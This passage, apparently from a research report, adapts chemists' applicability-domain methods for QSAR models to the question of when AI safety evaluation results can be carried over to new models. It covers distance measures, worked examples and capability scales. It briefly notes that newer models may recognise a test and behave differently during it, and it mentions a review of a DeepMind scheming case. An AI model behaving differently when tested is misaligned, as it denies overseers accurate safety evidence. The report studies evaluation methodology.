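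Models fitted to the same data tend to agree where the data are plentiful and consistent. They can differ more elsewhere, so their spread reflects both thin data and an erratic relationship between the descriptors and the endpoint. But models that agree can all be wrong. If every model in an ensemble used only log Kow, their predictions for the toxicity of the protein-binding substance with a log Kow of 2 would be close to each other but could all be off by a factor of a hundred.

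Most models that sort substances into classes, such as toxic and non-toxic, produce a probability for each class, which gives a measure of doubt that is easier to compute. A probability near 0.5 means that the substance lies close to the boundary between the classes. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition*, which predicts how drugs interact with proteins that pump substances out of cells, treats any prediction between 0.4 and 0.6 as out of domain.

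### Tests of whether distance predicts error

Sahigara and colleagues (2012) compared the methods on two neural-network models of the bioconcentration factor, a measure of how strongly a substance builds up in living things. Both models had 378 reference substances and five descriptors. One test set contained 95 substances split off at random from the same data, and the other contained 108 from a separate collection. For each method, the researchers set aside the substances outside the domain and calculated Q² for the rest. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the reference set's average.

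The results for the separate collection were as follows, with the 95th percentile as the threshold for the three distance methods:

| Method | Model 2: outside, of 108 | Model 2: Q² of the rest | Model 5: outside, of 108 | Model 5: Q² of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No domain | 0 | 0.616 | 0 | 0.633 |
| Range | 2 | 0.678 | 1 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis distance from centre | 5 | 0.624 | 6 | 0.621 |
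| Euclidean distance from centre | 12 | 0.718 | 11 | 0.673 |
| Five nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 13 | 0.745 | 7 | 0.656 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.721 | 21 | 0.643 |
| Density | 46 | 0.766 | 47 | 0.813 |

Most of the methods do remove some bad predictions. For Model 2, leaving out the two substances outside the range raised Q² from 0.616 to 0.678 because their errors were so large. The nearest-neighbour method improves Model 2 nearly as much as the density method while discarding 13 substances instead of 46, but it achieves little for Model 5. Much of the gain for Model 2 also comes from excluding three substances whose bioconcentration the model badly underestimated, and which several methods placed outside.

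Mahalanobis distance did worst. In three of the four combinations of model and test set, the model's errors were smaller for substances outside its domain than for those inside. Leverage ranks substances in the same order, so this result should also concern people who use leverage.

The gains were much smaller on the randomly split test set. For Model 2, Q² was 0.797 with no domain and 0.831 with the best method, density, which excluded 29 of the 95 substances. The convex hull excluded 22 and slightly lowered Q². These test substances closely resembled the reference set, so unfamiliarity caused less error for a domain to remove.

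Hou and colleagues had a similar problem when they predicted how strongly chemicals bind to a protein that carries thyroid hormone. They used leverage to define the model's domain, and 97.5% of one test set and 96.0% of another fell inside it. All the chemicals came from the same collection, so they warn that these figures reflect similarity within that collection and do not prove that the model works more broadly. Q² was only 0.58 and 0.55 on the two sets, and on the first set the average error was nearly twice as large for strong binders as for weak ones.

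Direct comparisons of many measures tend to favour those that use the models' predictions. *Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis* (Tetko, Sushko and Pandey, 2008) studied toxicity to a single-celled freshwater organism. Slides from CADASTER, a European project on computer methods for assessing chemicals, reproduce its ranking of 14 measures. On validation data, disagreement across a group of separate models had an average rank of 1.1, where 1 is best. Disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks came next at 2.5. The best measure based on Euclidean distance averaged 5.4, the best based on leverage 6.3 and the best based on Tanimoto similarity 6.8.

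In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) ran a broader test with ten data sets and six kinds of classifier. They compared measures of novelty, such as distance to the five nearest neighbours, with measures of confidence, such as the predicted class probability. For each classifier, every confidence measure ranked at least as well on average as every novelty measure. With random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, the class probability sorted reliable from unreliable predictions better than chance on all ten data sets, while the best novelty measure did so on five.

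For their data on mutations in bacteria, they scored each ranking by the area under a curve, which would be 0.80 with the errors in random order and 0.96 with an ideal ranking. Ranking by class probability scored 0.87, while ranking by average distance to the five nearest neighbours scored 0.79, no better than chance.

Klingspohn and colleagues explain that a substance far from the reference set can still be easy to classify, because it may also lie far from the boundary between the classes, on the correct side. A substance with many near neighbours can be hard to classify if it lies on the boundary, where small differences in structure decide the class. Novelty measures cannot distinguish these cases because they ignore the known classes of the reference substances.

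Distance is still useful despite these results. Klingspohn and colleagues mostly split their data at random, so, as in Sahigara's random test set, few of the test substances would have been very unfamiliar. Confidence is also least trustworthy for unfamiliar substances. In a simple linear classifier, the predicted probability always rises as a case moves away from the decision boundary, even in a region with no tested substances. The best measure may also depend on the reference set, since R. P. Sheridan reported in 2015 that the relative importance of different measures for estimating error varies with the diversity of the training set. A sensible assessor would use a confidence measure to rank ordinary cases and a distance measure to identify unusual ones.

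### Coverage against reliability

Toma and colleagues studied models of plasma protein binding, which determines how much of a drug circulates freely in the blood. They measured how much restricting each model to its domain improves accuracy, and how many compounds this excludes. They tried seven ways of defining the domain and reported the one they chose for each model. They measured accuracy by r², the share of the variation in the data that the predictions explain.

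For two models that covered all types of drug, applying the domain excluded few compounds and improved r² only slightly. One model's r² rose from 0.65 to 0.68 with 98% of the validation compounds kept, and the other's rose from 0.70 to 0.72 with 87% kept. Results varied far more among the narrower models for particular electrical charges. For neutral compounds, r² rose from 0.47 to 0.75, but only half the compounds remained. For bases, the domain excluded 40% of the compounds, and r² rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

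The most impressive gain in r², from 0.46 to 0.86 with 62% of compounds kept, means very little. It was for zwitterions, molecules that carry both positive and negative charges. The validation set had eight of them, so about five remained, and their typical error rose from 0.21 to 0.23. Unlike the typical error, r² depends on how widely the remaining compounds vary, so it can improve when the predictions do not. Toma and colleagues also appear to have picked the domain method for each model by its gains on the validation compounds, which would make those gains larger than the gains on new compounds.

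A stricter similarity cut-off can improve accuracy but exclude most cases. *Skin Doctor*, a set of models that predict skin allergy, defines its domain by average Tanimoto similarity to the five nearest reference substances. A cut-off of 0.75 raised one model's score from 0.41 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but kept only 28% of the test substances. A cut-off of 0.50 removed only about 3% of them and barely changed the overall score, although predictions for the removed substances were very poor, scoring 0.2 or lower.

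Some modellers keep coverage high by combining methods. Vallés-Pardo and colleagues run four checks, on Tanimoto similarity, Euclidean distance, leverage and range, and accept a substance that passes any one of them. This rule would accept the substance at 6.0 in the ten-substance example because it passes on leverage, even though it fails on range. Vallés-Pardo and colleagues also tell the user which checks a substance passed, which is more useful than the combined result.

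A verdict of in or out discards information the modeller already has. In the ten-substance example, the leverage limit falls at a log Kow of about 6.46. Substances at 6.4 and 6.5 get opposite verdicts, although their leverages are 0.58 and 0.61. A substance at 3.25 gets the same verdict as the one at 6.4, although its leverage is only 0.10. The continuous score preserves these differences and lets people with different needs set different limits. In the slides *Applicability Domain*, Hanser contrasts two uses of a model that is 83% accurate. Someone screening a million substances can work with that average, but someone assessing the risk of one substance needs to know how reliable the prediction for that substance is.

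A modeller can turn a score into an expected error by sorting test substances by the score and measuring the error rate at each level. Klingspohn and colleagues did this for the mutation data, scoring random forest predictions by class probability. Error rates stayed below 10% for the most confident 30% of predictions and rose sharply over the least confident 10–20%. A user who rejected the least confident 20% could largely avoid error rates above 30%. With novelty measures, the error rate was nearly the same at every level, so no cut-off would have helped much.

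A cut-off chosen this way is based on measured errors, whereas the 95th percentile and the warning leverage depend only on where the reference substances lie. But it requires enough test results at each distance, and these are scarcest at large distances. *Skin Doctor*'s estimate for its most unfamiliar substances comes from about 3% of a test set. For a substance further out than any in the test set, the modeller has no measured error and must extrapolate the error curve as well as the prediction.

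## Applying the method to AI systems

Nobody appears to have published an applicability domain for AI safety evidence, though some publications come close. Yang and Kar (2025), in *Applicability Domain for Trustable Predictions*, survey ways to define a domain for machine-learning models, but their aim is to judge whether to trust a model's own predictions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes an audit of the steps between a benchmark score and a claim about real use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict new models' scores, mostly on capability tests, from the scores of older models. In robotics, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues that safety evidence can carry over between generations of a robot only while its assumptions and statistical bounds remain valid. Adapting the chemists' method to AI systems is therefore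 a proposal that combines work from several fields and has no track record as a whole.

### The five principles for AI systems

Each of the OECD principles has a fairly direct equivalent:

| Principle for a QSAR | Equivalent for AI safety evidence |
|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | A defined safety property and the test that measures it |
| Unambiguous algorithm | A written rule for inferring a new system's result from old ones |
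| Defined applicability domain | A stated range of systems, setups and uses that the rule covers |
| Goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity | A test of the rule on held-out systems |
| Mechanistic interpretation, if possible | A reason why the result should transfer |

"Complies with harmful requests" is as vague an endpoint as "toxic to fish". *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) paired the prompts from each of five popular safety benchmarks with the scorer from each, and tested all 25 combinations on 13 open models. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. The scorer affected the results more than the prompts did, so an evaluator who uses different scorers for an old and a new system may mistake the change of scorer for a change in safety. The definition of the endpoint should specify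 the prompts, the scorer, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

The rule for inferring safety can be as simple as assuming that a new system will score the same as the nearest tested system, or that its score will lie on a line fitted to older results. Developers already use such rules without writing them down. When Google relied on evaluations of an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, it in effect assumed that the released version would score about the same. A written rule would add a number, such as "within three percentage points", so that later tests could show the rule to be wrong. The evaluator has to write the rule before seeing the new results, or they could adjust it to fit.

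The stated domain has to cover the conditions of use as well as the model. Reynolds checks whether two pieces of evidence match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period. A domain for an AI system might be "models within distance *t* of the reference set, working as single agents, with the input filter on, for requests in English from the general public". Reynolds also argues that no single number can summarise how well evidence supports an extension to new cases, because the number would hide which part of the support is missing. This is a good objection to relying on distance alone. Distance suits features that vary by degree, such as skill at a task, but a checklist is better for features that are present or absent, such as a filter.

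Held-out systems are those not used to choose the rule, the descriptors or the cut-off. Keeping them separate is difficult if developers use the same safety tests to improve their next models. *Who Improves the Robot?* similarly argues that outside judgments can't serve as an untouched final evaluation once they have influenced later designs. Evaluators would need to keep some test prompts private.

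It is easiest to explain why a safety result should transfer to a new system when the developer hasn't changed the part of the system that produces the result. Suppose a filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. If the developer replaces the model and leaves the filter alone, the filter should block the same requests as before. There is no equally simple reason to expect the new model to refuse the requests that get through.

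Plausible reasons can still be wrong. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented information) because the tools retrieved real documents. A later study found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. The OECD asks developers to state whether they proposed a mechanism before or after fitting the model, and the same question would be useful here. In medical simulation, a reason matters less when direct evidence is strong. Pathmanathan and Gray (2018) point out in *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology* that strong, relevant validation of a whole heart model reduces the need for evidence about its assumptions. AI evaluators rarely have validation that strong, so they depend more on good reasons.

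### A worked example with three new models

Suppose an evaluator has measured how often each of twenty models complies with harmful cyber requests. The evaluator describes the models by general capability and cyber skill, on standardised scales where 0 is the average of the twenty and one unit is a standard deviation. All twenty lie between −2 and 2 on both scales. The descriptors have a correlation of 0.9, since models that are good at most things tend to be good at cyber tasks too. Three new models then arrive:

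| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cyber skill | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.4 | 45 | 7.1 |
| Leverage | 0.17 | 2.42 | 0.42 |
| Range check (±2) | inside | inside | outside |
| Chi-square cut-off (5.99) | inside | outside | outside |
| Small-sample cut-off (7.88) | inside | outside | inside |
| Warning leverage (0.45) | inside | outside | inside |

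With a correlation of 0.9, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a model at (x, y) is (x² − 1.8xy + y²)/0.19. The chi-square cut-off is the value that 5% of models would exceed if they followed the same bell-shaped distribution as the reference set and the evaluator knew its centre and spread exactly. The small-sample cut-off allows for the error in estimating both from only twenty models.

Model A is unremarkable. Its leverage is close to 0.15, the average for the twenty tested models.

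Model B is weak in general but well above average at cyber tasks. It passes the range check, but no tested model has this combination of values. Its leverage is above 1, the maximum possible for a member of a reference set.

The twenty results are a poor guide to Model B because they can't show which descriptor matters. Suppose one rule predicts a compliance rate of 20% plus 5 percentage points for each unit of cyber skill, and another uses general capability instead. For the tested models, the two predictions typically differ by about two points, which noise in the tests could hide. Both rules predict 27.5% for Model A, but for Model B the first predicts 27.5% and the second 12.5%. Reynolds describes the same problem in benchmarks, using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's observation that rival generalisations can agree on every case examined so far and disagree on the next. Testing two or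 three more specialists would do more to show which descriptor matters than testing twenty more models like A.

Both rules predict 33% for Model C, but they assume the trend continues beyond the strongest model tested. The checks also disagree, so an evaluator who wanted to accept Model C could choose a check that allows it. The evaluator should therefore choose the check in advance.

The small-sample cut-off also becomes more lenient as the reference set shrinks. With six models instead of twenty, the cut-off would rise to about 20, and Model C would pass easily. The cut-off tests whether a new model would be surprising, and few models would surprise an evaluator who has seen only six. To find out whether the old evidence is good enough to rely on, evaluators have to measure prediction errors.

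### Few reference systems, many of them related

Wang and colleagues had data on 121 substances for their fish equation, while an AI evaluator may have comparable results for only a few dozen systems. Even capability results are incomplete, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos found when they collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and about 77% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score.

Many of these systems are also related, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. Four similar results from one company are therefore weaker evidence than four from different companies. Suppose the twenty models in the example belong to five families of four, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.7. By a standard formula, the twenty models provide as much information for estimating an average as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.7), or about six, independent models.

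Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor and so are not independent. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that splits each language's value into a part shared by its family and a part of its own. In a study of how two grammatical features are associated, this model fitted the data far better than one that treated the languages as independent. An evaluator could treat developers, or lines of models, as families, and use a known developer's record to make predictions about its next model. Predictions for a new developer would need a wider margin of error, because the part shared by its models would be unknown.

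Outsiders may not know which models are related, but they can look for clues in the models' outputs. A method called PhyloLM gives models the same snippets of text to continue and compares the first four characters of their continuations, much as a biologist compares variants of genes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 30 models, PhyloLM ranked pairs of models differently from the paper's own measure. Until such methods agree, evaluators should check whether their conclusions hold under more than one way of grouping the models.

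Evaluators can add cases with little extra work by testing the same models with different tools, safeguards or fine-tuning. These variants would show how much the setup matters, but they wouldn't reveal much about an unfamiliar developer's models.

### No agreed descriptors

Chemists choose descriptors separately for each endpoint, such as Kow for narcosis. An AI evaluator could do the same, and keep a descriptor only if it improves predictions for held-out systems.

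With so few systems, some descriptors will look useful by luck. If an evaluator tries 40 irrelevant ones, about two will appear related to the result at the usual 5% significance level. It would be safer to fix a short list in advance and give a reason for each choice.

Adding more capability scores may not help much. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in models' scores on shared benchmarks, so dozens of scores may contain little more information than two descriptors. Capability scores also can't distinguish two equally capable models if only one refuses harmful requests, just as log Kow can't distinguish the alcohol from the reactive substance.

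The evaluator should include at least one descriptor that measures safety behaviour directly, such as the new system's responses to a small set of safety prompts. This requires some new tests, but far fewer than a full evaluation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos take a similar approach with capabilities, using a few of a model's scores to predict the rest.

Some differences will have no numerical descriptor, so the evaluator can write exclusion rules for them, like those chemists use for reactive groups of atoms. For example, a system could count as outside the domain if it has long-term memory and no reference system does, regardless of its measured distance.

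### New frontier models at the edge

Developers usually release a frontier model because it can do more than its predecessors, so it will tend to lie just beyond the reference set, as Model C does. A strict range check would reject nearly every such model. Rejection may be right for some endpoints, but the check would not help an evaluator distinguish a small advance from a large one.

A better approach is to compare the new step with earlier ones. Model C is 0.6 beyond the upper limit of the tested range. Suppose each of the last three generations extended the range by 0.5 to 0.7, and the rule predicted their compliance rates to within three points. The evaluator would then have some reason to trust the rule for another step of that size. A model at 4.0 would be a step of 2.0, and the rule's past successes would be little help in judging whether to trust it that far.

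This reasoning fails if behaviour changes abruptly. *In silico trials*, a paper on computer simulations of medical products, describes engineers' usual assumption that a model's error stays small and roughly constant over a wide range of inputs, then grows smoothly. The assumption is reasonable for a material that stretches elastically until it reaches a known yield point. Nobody has a comparable theory of when a language model's behaviour will change. So for the most severe harms, developers should repeat at least the most important tests on each frontier model, even if the step looks ordinary.

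### Changing setups

Developers can change an AI system's model or setup after release, whereas a chemical's structure is fixed. The evaluator should therefore treat each setup as a separate case and state which exact version the results apply to.

Outsiders can't measure how far an AI system is from the tested version unless they can tell which version is running. *Silent Updates* (2026) offers criteria for judging whether AI providers make this possible. The criteria distinguish an identifier for one version from a label such as "latest", which a provider can redirect to another model. A provider gets credit for traceability only if an outsider can connect the model available through its standard programming interface to a specific published safety evaluation. Another criterion is whether the provider systematically repeats safety evaluations after updates.

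Testing each component once and combining the results can miss problems that appear only when the components work together, though it would require less testing. Pathmanathan and Gray describe hierarchical validation, an engineering practice that tests the parts, the subsystems and the whole. They consider whole-system tests especially important in physiology, where the system can behave in ways that nobody could predict from its parts. The external review of DeepMind's scheming case raised a similar concern about testing a model without its memory and tools. An evaluator could use component tests to choose which setups to test as a whole.

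### Hiding the newest generation

Testing a rule on randomly chosen systems would make it look too good, because close relatives of each hidden system would remain in the reference set. It is more realistic to hide the newest generation, since the evaluator will use the rule to make predictions about future systems. The test could work as follows:

1. Run the same safety test, with the same scorer, on systems from several generations.
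2. Hide all results from the newest generation, including minor variants.
3. Choose the rule, the descriptors and the distance measure using only the older results.
4. Predict each hidden result, and record the system's distance from the older systems.
5. Reveal the results and calculate the errors.
6. Repeat the exercise for earlier generations, each time using only the systems that came before.
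7. Plot the errors against distance, with a separate plot for each endpoint.

The plot should distinguish systems that were less safe than predicted from those that were safer, because underestimating a compliance rate by ten points could lead to a dangerous release, while overestimating it by ten points would probably lead only to unnecessary tests.

The way evaluators choose which cases to hold out can greatly affect the measured error. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) covers six prediction tasks on how drugs behave in the body. Holding out compounds at the structural frontier of the data raised the error by a median of 87% compared with a more ordinary split of the same proportions.

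Zeng and Papailiopoulos have come closest to running this test on AI models. They predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from before each model's release and five of that model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, only slightly worse than the 4.6 points they obtained for scores hidden throughout their data. This is encouraging, especially since they note that repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. But their benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and work with tools, and safety results may not follow the same pattern. The median also doesn't show how large the worst errors were.

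*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) is a little more relevant to safety. It used older Llama and Qwen models to adjust a benchmark so that it would rank newer models by helpfulness and honesty. The paper describes the result as only "somewhat generalizable" and advises against applying it directly.

A small amount of suitable safety data exists. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports results for older and newer models from nine product families, all tested on the same 40 scenarios and scored by the same panel of four judges. That is enough for one round of the test, with nine predictions. Even if all nine were accurate and the families were independent, the rule's true failure rate could be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. With 27 accurate predictions, the limit would fall to about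 10%. The first plots could therefore expose a bad rule, but not show that a rule is reliable enough for severe risks.

The evaluator should also compare the rule with the simple assumption that each new system will score the same as its predecessor. If the rule does no better, its descriptors aren't improving its predictions. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) made a similar comparison in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, but they varied the age of the test questions and kept the models fixed. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, a model's score on the most recent year's questions predicted its next score with about a third less error than its average over all earlier years did. Errors grew steadily as the gap in time widened, and the largest errors grew most, so an evaluator should plot the worst errors as well as the typical ones.

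Researchers in other fields already use such results to set a cut-off. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) reports that a model's errors grew with distance from its training data, and that its own estimates of those errors became less reliable. The researchers chose the cut-off with the best F1 score, which balances false acceptances against false rejections. With it, they wrongly accepted only 0.64% of cases. AI evaluators may want a stricter cut-off, because wrongly relying on old safety evidence can do far more harm than repeating a test.

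Environmental scientists who make maps from scattered measurements use an "area of applicability". *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) explains that they set the cut-off for this area using the distances that occurred when they tested the model on held-out data. Setting a cut-off the same way would make sense for AI systems.

The exercise also depends on accurate safety results for the hidden systems. The accuracy of those results is doubtful if newer models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

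### The precedent in medical simulation

Engineers who simulate medical devices have long had to rely on evidence from conditions unlike those of actual use, because they can't always check a prediction inside a living patient, for ethical, technical or financial reasons. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for judging whether the available evidence supports a simulation's "context of use", meaning its specific role in a decision. The method breaks that question into narrower ones, which assessors answer with evidence and expert judgment.

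*In silico trials* gives an example of the gap between what is tested and what is predicted. Engineers might validate a model of bone around a hip implant by measuring strain on a synthetic bone in a laboratory, then use the model to predict how real bone will change in patients. Patients' bones and movements vary far more than the laboratory conditions, and strain is not the outcome of interest. AI evaluators face similar gaps when they test an agent on a simulated network and draw conclusions about a real one, or measure refusals and draw conclusions about harm.

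Engineers can also describe the intended use wrongly. In the hip example, they might underestimate how many steps patients take in a year. The simulation would then be credible for a use that doesn't match real life. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a system in brief conversations when customers leave it working alone for hours.

Expert questions can uncover a difference that nobody thought to record as a descriptor, while a distance measure is easier for others to reproduce and to check against later errors. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest using their method to plan validation as well as to judge it. Someone evaluating an AI system could likewise start with the questions, then turn some of the answers into descriptors.

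Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, show how a similar assessment works for a modified product. They simulated a metal plate that surgeons use to repair broken ribs, and the simulation agreed with bending tests of the existing design to within 5%. They then relied on the simulation alone to assess a change in the number of screw holes, and it predicted a difference of less than 0.2%. For plates with new curved shapes, they also ran physical tests and found errors within the 10% they had allowed.

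Park and Lee followed ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard that sets the required rigour according to how much a decision depends on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. AI evaluators could adopt the same principle. If old results are the only evidence for releasing a new system, the cut-off should be stricter than if they supplement new tests. The standard also includes a grade for how relevant the validation is to the intended use, and Park and Lee gave their validation the second-highest of four grades. They chose their grades by professional judgment, without a distance measure. They deliberately limited the domain to titanium plates of the same family in one kind of bending test, and they acknowledge that physical tests of the changed hole designs would add useful evidence.

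AI evaluators have less reason than Park and Lee to trust a prediction about a modified design, because they lack well-tested physical laws that apply to both the original and the modified version. ASME wrote its standard mainly for models based on such laws. *In silico trials* argues that people can judge machine-learning models only by induction from past cases, so these models are "never truly validated" and may need continuous testing. For models that rest only partly on known mechanisms, its first recommendation is never to trust a prediction outside the range of validated inputs. A rule for transferring AI safety results would have even less theory behind it. An evaluator who followed that recommendation would treat Model C as outside the domain, despite its acceptable leverage, until tests on hidden generations showed that the rule works for steps of that size.

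## Distance in capability

Capability distance is the difference between what two systems can do, measured on a stated scale. It is an obvious descriptor for AI safety evidence because developers already measure capability, and a more capable model may be able to do harm that its predecessor could not. Several scales exist, and they differ in what one unit means and in whether a step near the bottom is comparable to a step of the same size near the top.

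A capability scale needs comparable steps because distance formulas subtract one value from another. Suppose an evaluator has results for five models that can handle tasks of up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and a new model can handle tasks of up to 32 hours. Measured in hours, the new model has a leverage of 4.7, far above the warning value of 1.2. Measured in doublings, it is one step beyond the 16-hour model, the same gap as between the earlier models, and its leverage is 1.1, just below the warning value.

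Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If so, evaluators can trust the ranking of models more than the distances between them. They would have to justify a scale by how well it works, for instance by showing that errors in predicting safety results grow steadily along it.

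### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It doesn't reflect improvements in methods or data, so some developers adjust for these and call the result effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times as much compute.

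Suppose a developer's old training method gives error rates of 40%, 36% and 32% on a set of coding problems at 1, 2 and 4 units of compute. A new model, trained with 2 units and better data, has an error rate of 32%. Its effective compute is 4 units. Measured in doublings of effective compute, half of its improvement over the smallest model comes from compute and half from data.

One doubling therefore has a clear meaning in terms of the old method, but each doubling may not change the risk by the same amount. Also, if the new model does better than every model trained with the old method, the developer can only find K by extending the old curve beyond its data.

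Under Anthropic's policy, a fourfold increase in effective compute was one of the triggers for a new full assessment. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, using a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. The measured distance would depend on the weights, and Anthropic described the measurement as an open research question. It had no metric for later gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, so it used elapsed time in months instead.

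### Item response theory

A percentage score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the ability of the model. Item response theory, which educational testers use for exams, separates the two by estimating them together. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every question. The effect on percentages varies:

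| Difficulty of question | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 3 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

The two models are one unit apart in every row, but the gap between their percentages is three times as large on the middle question as on the easy one.

The abilities and difficulties aren't known in advance, so a program adjusts values for all of them until the predicted results match the observed ones as closely as possible. Two models that took different tests can then be placed on the same scale, provided that enough other models took both tests. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction.

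The formula also shows why an easy test can establish that a strong model has high ability but can't measure that ability precisely. With n questions of equal difficulty and a success rate of p, the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 100 questions, that is 0.2 units at a success rate of 50% and 1.0 at 99%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies a similar method to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the formula

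score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function in the Rasch model, C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

Setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

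According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One point is therefore defined only as a twentieth of the gap between those two models. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, the frontier was rising by 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the reference point.

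The ECI agrees well with other measures of general capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, with a measure built from different benchmarks. This is strong evidence that both measures rank models sensibly over a wide range, but weaker evidence about the gap between neighbouring models. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the two measures typically disagree by about 0.3 standard deviations. The frontier advances by about 1.2 standard deviations a year on either measure, so the two could easily disagree by three months of progress, which may be as large as the gap an evaluator wants to measure.

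Equal steps on the index are comparable only in a limited sense. On any one benchmark, each unit of C multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but that factor varies between benchmarks, from 2.7 on one with a slope of 1 to 20 on one with a slope of 3. The top of the scale is also less certain than the middle, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these are.

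A single index also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If the endpoint is compliance with harmful cyber requests, two models with the same ECI could differ widely in the relevant skill.

As of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

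### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times people on each task, runs the model on it several times, and fits a curve:

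log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. Setting p to one half gives a horizon of log₂ t = α/β, where each unit is a doubling of human time. The formula is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time used as the difficulty. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is about 2 hours 17 minutes, a difference of about five doublings.

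A time horizon in hours is easier to grasp than a score in index points, but it is also easy to misread. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A safety claim depends on which of these groups a dangerous task falls into, which the horizon doesn't show. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work.

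Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether equal proportional increases in time horizon are comparable. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight line that relates log human time to difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI models, although some take people fifteen times as long as others. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A distance measured in doublings would be too large for models in the flat region.

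Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the estimated ability, α, when the horizon seems doubtful. After rescaling, their ability estimates nearly matched the horizons from the straight-line method. METR's plot may therefore work better as a scale of ability than of human time, which helps if it is used as a descriptor. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the roughly linear pattern may not hold for longer tasks.

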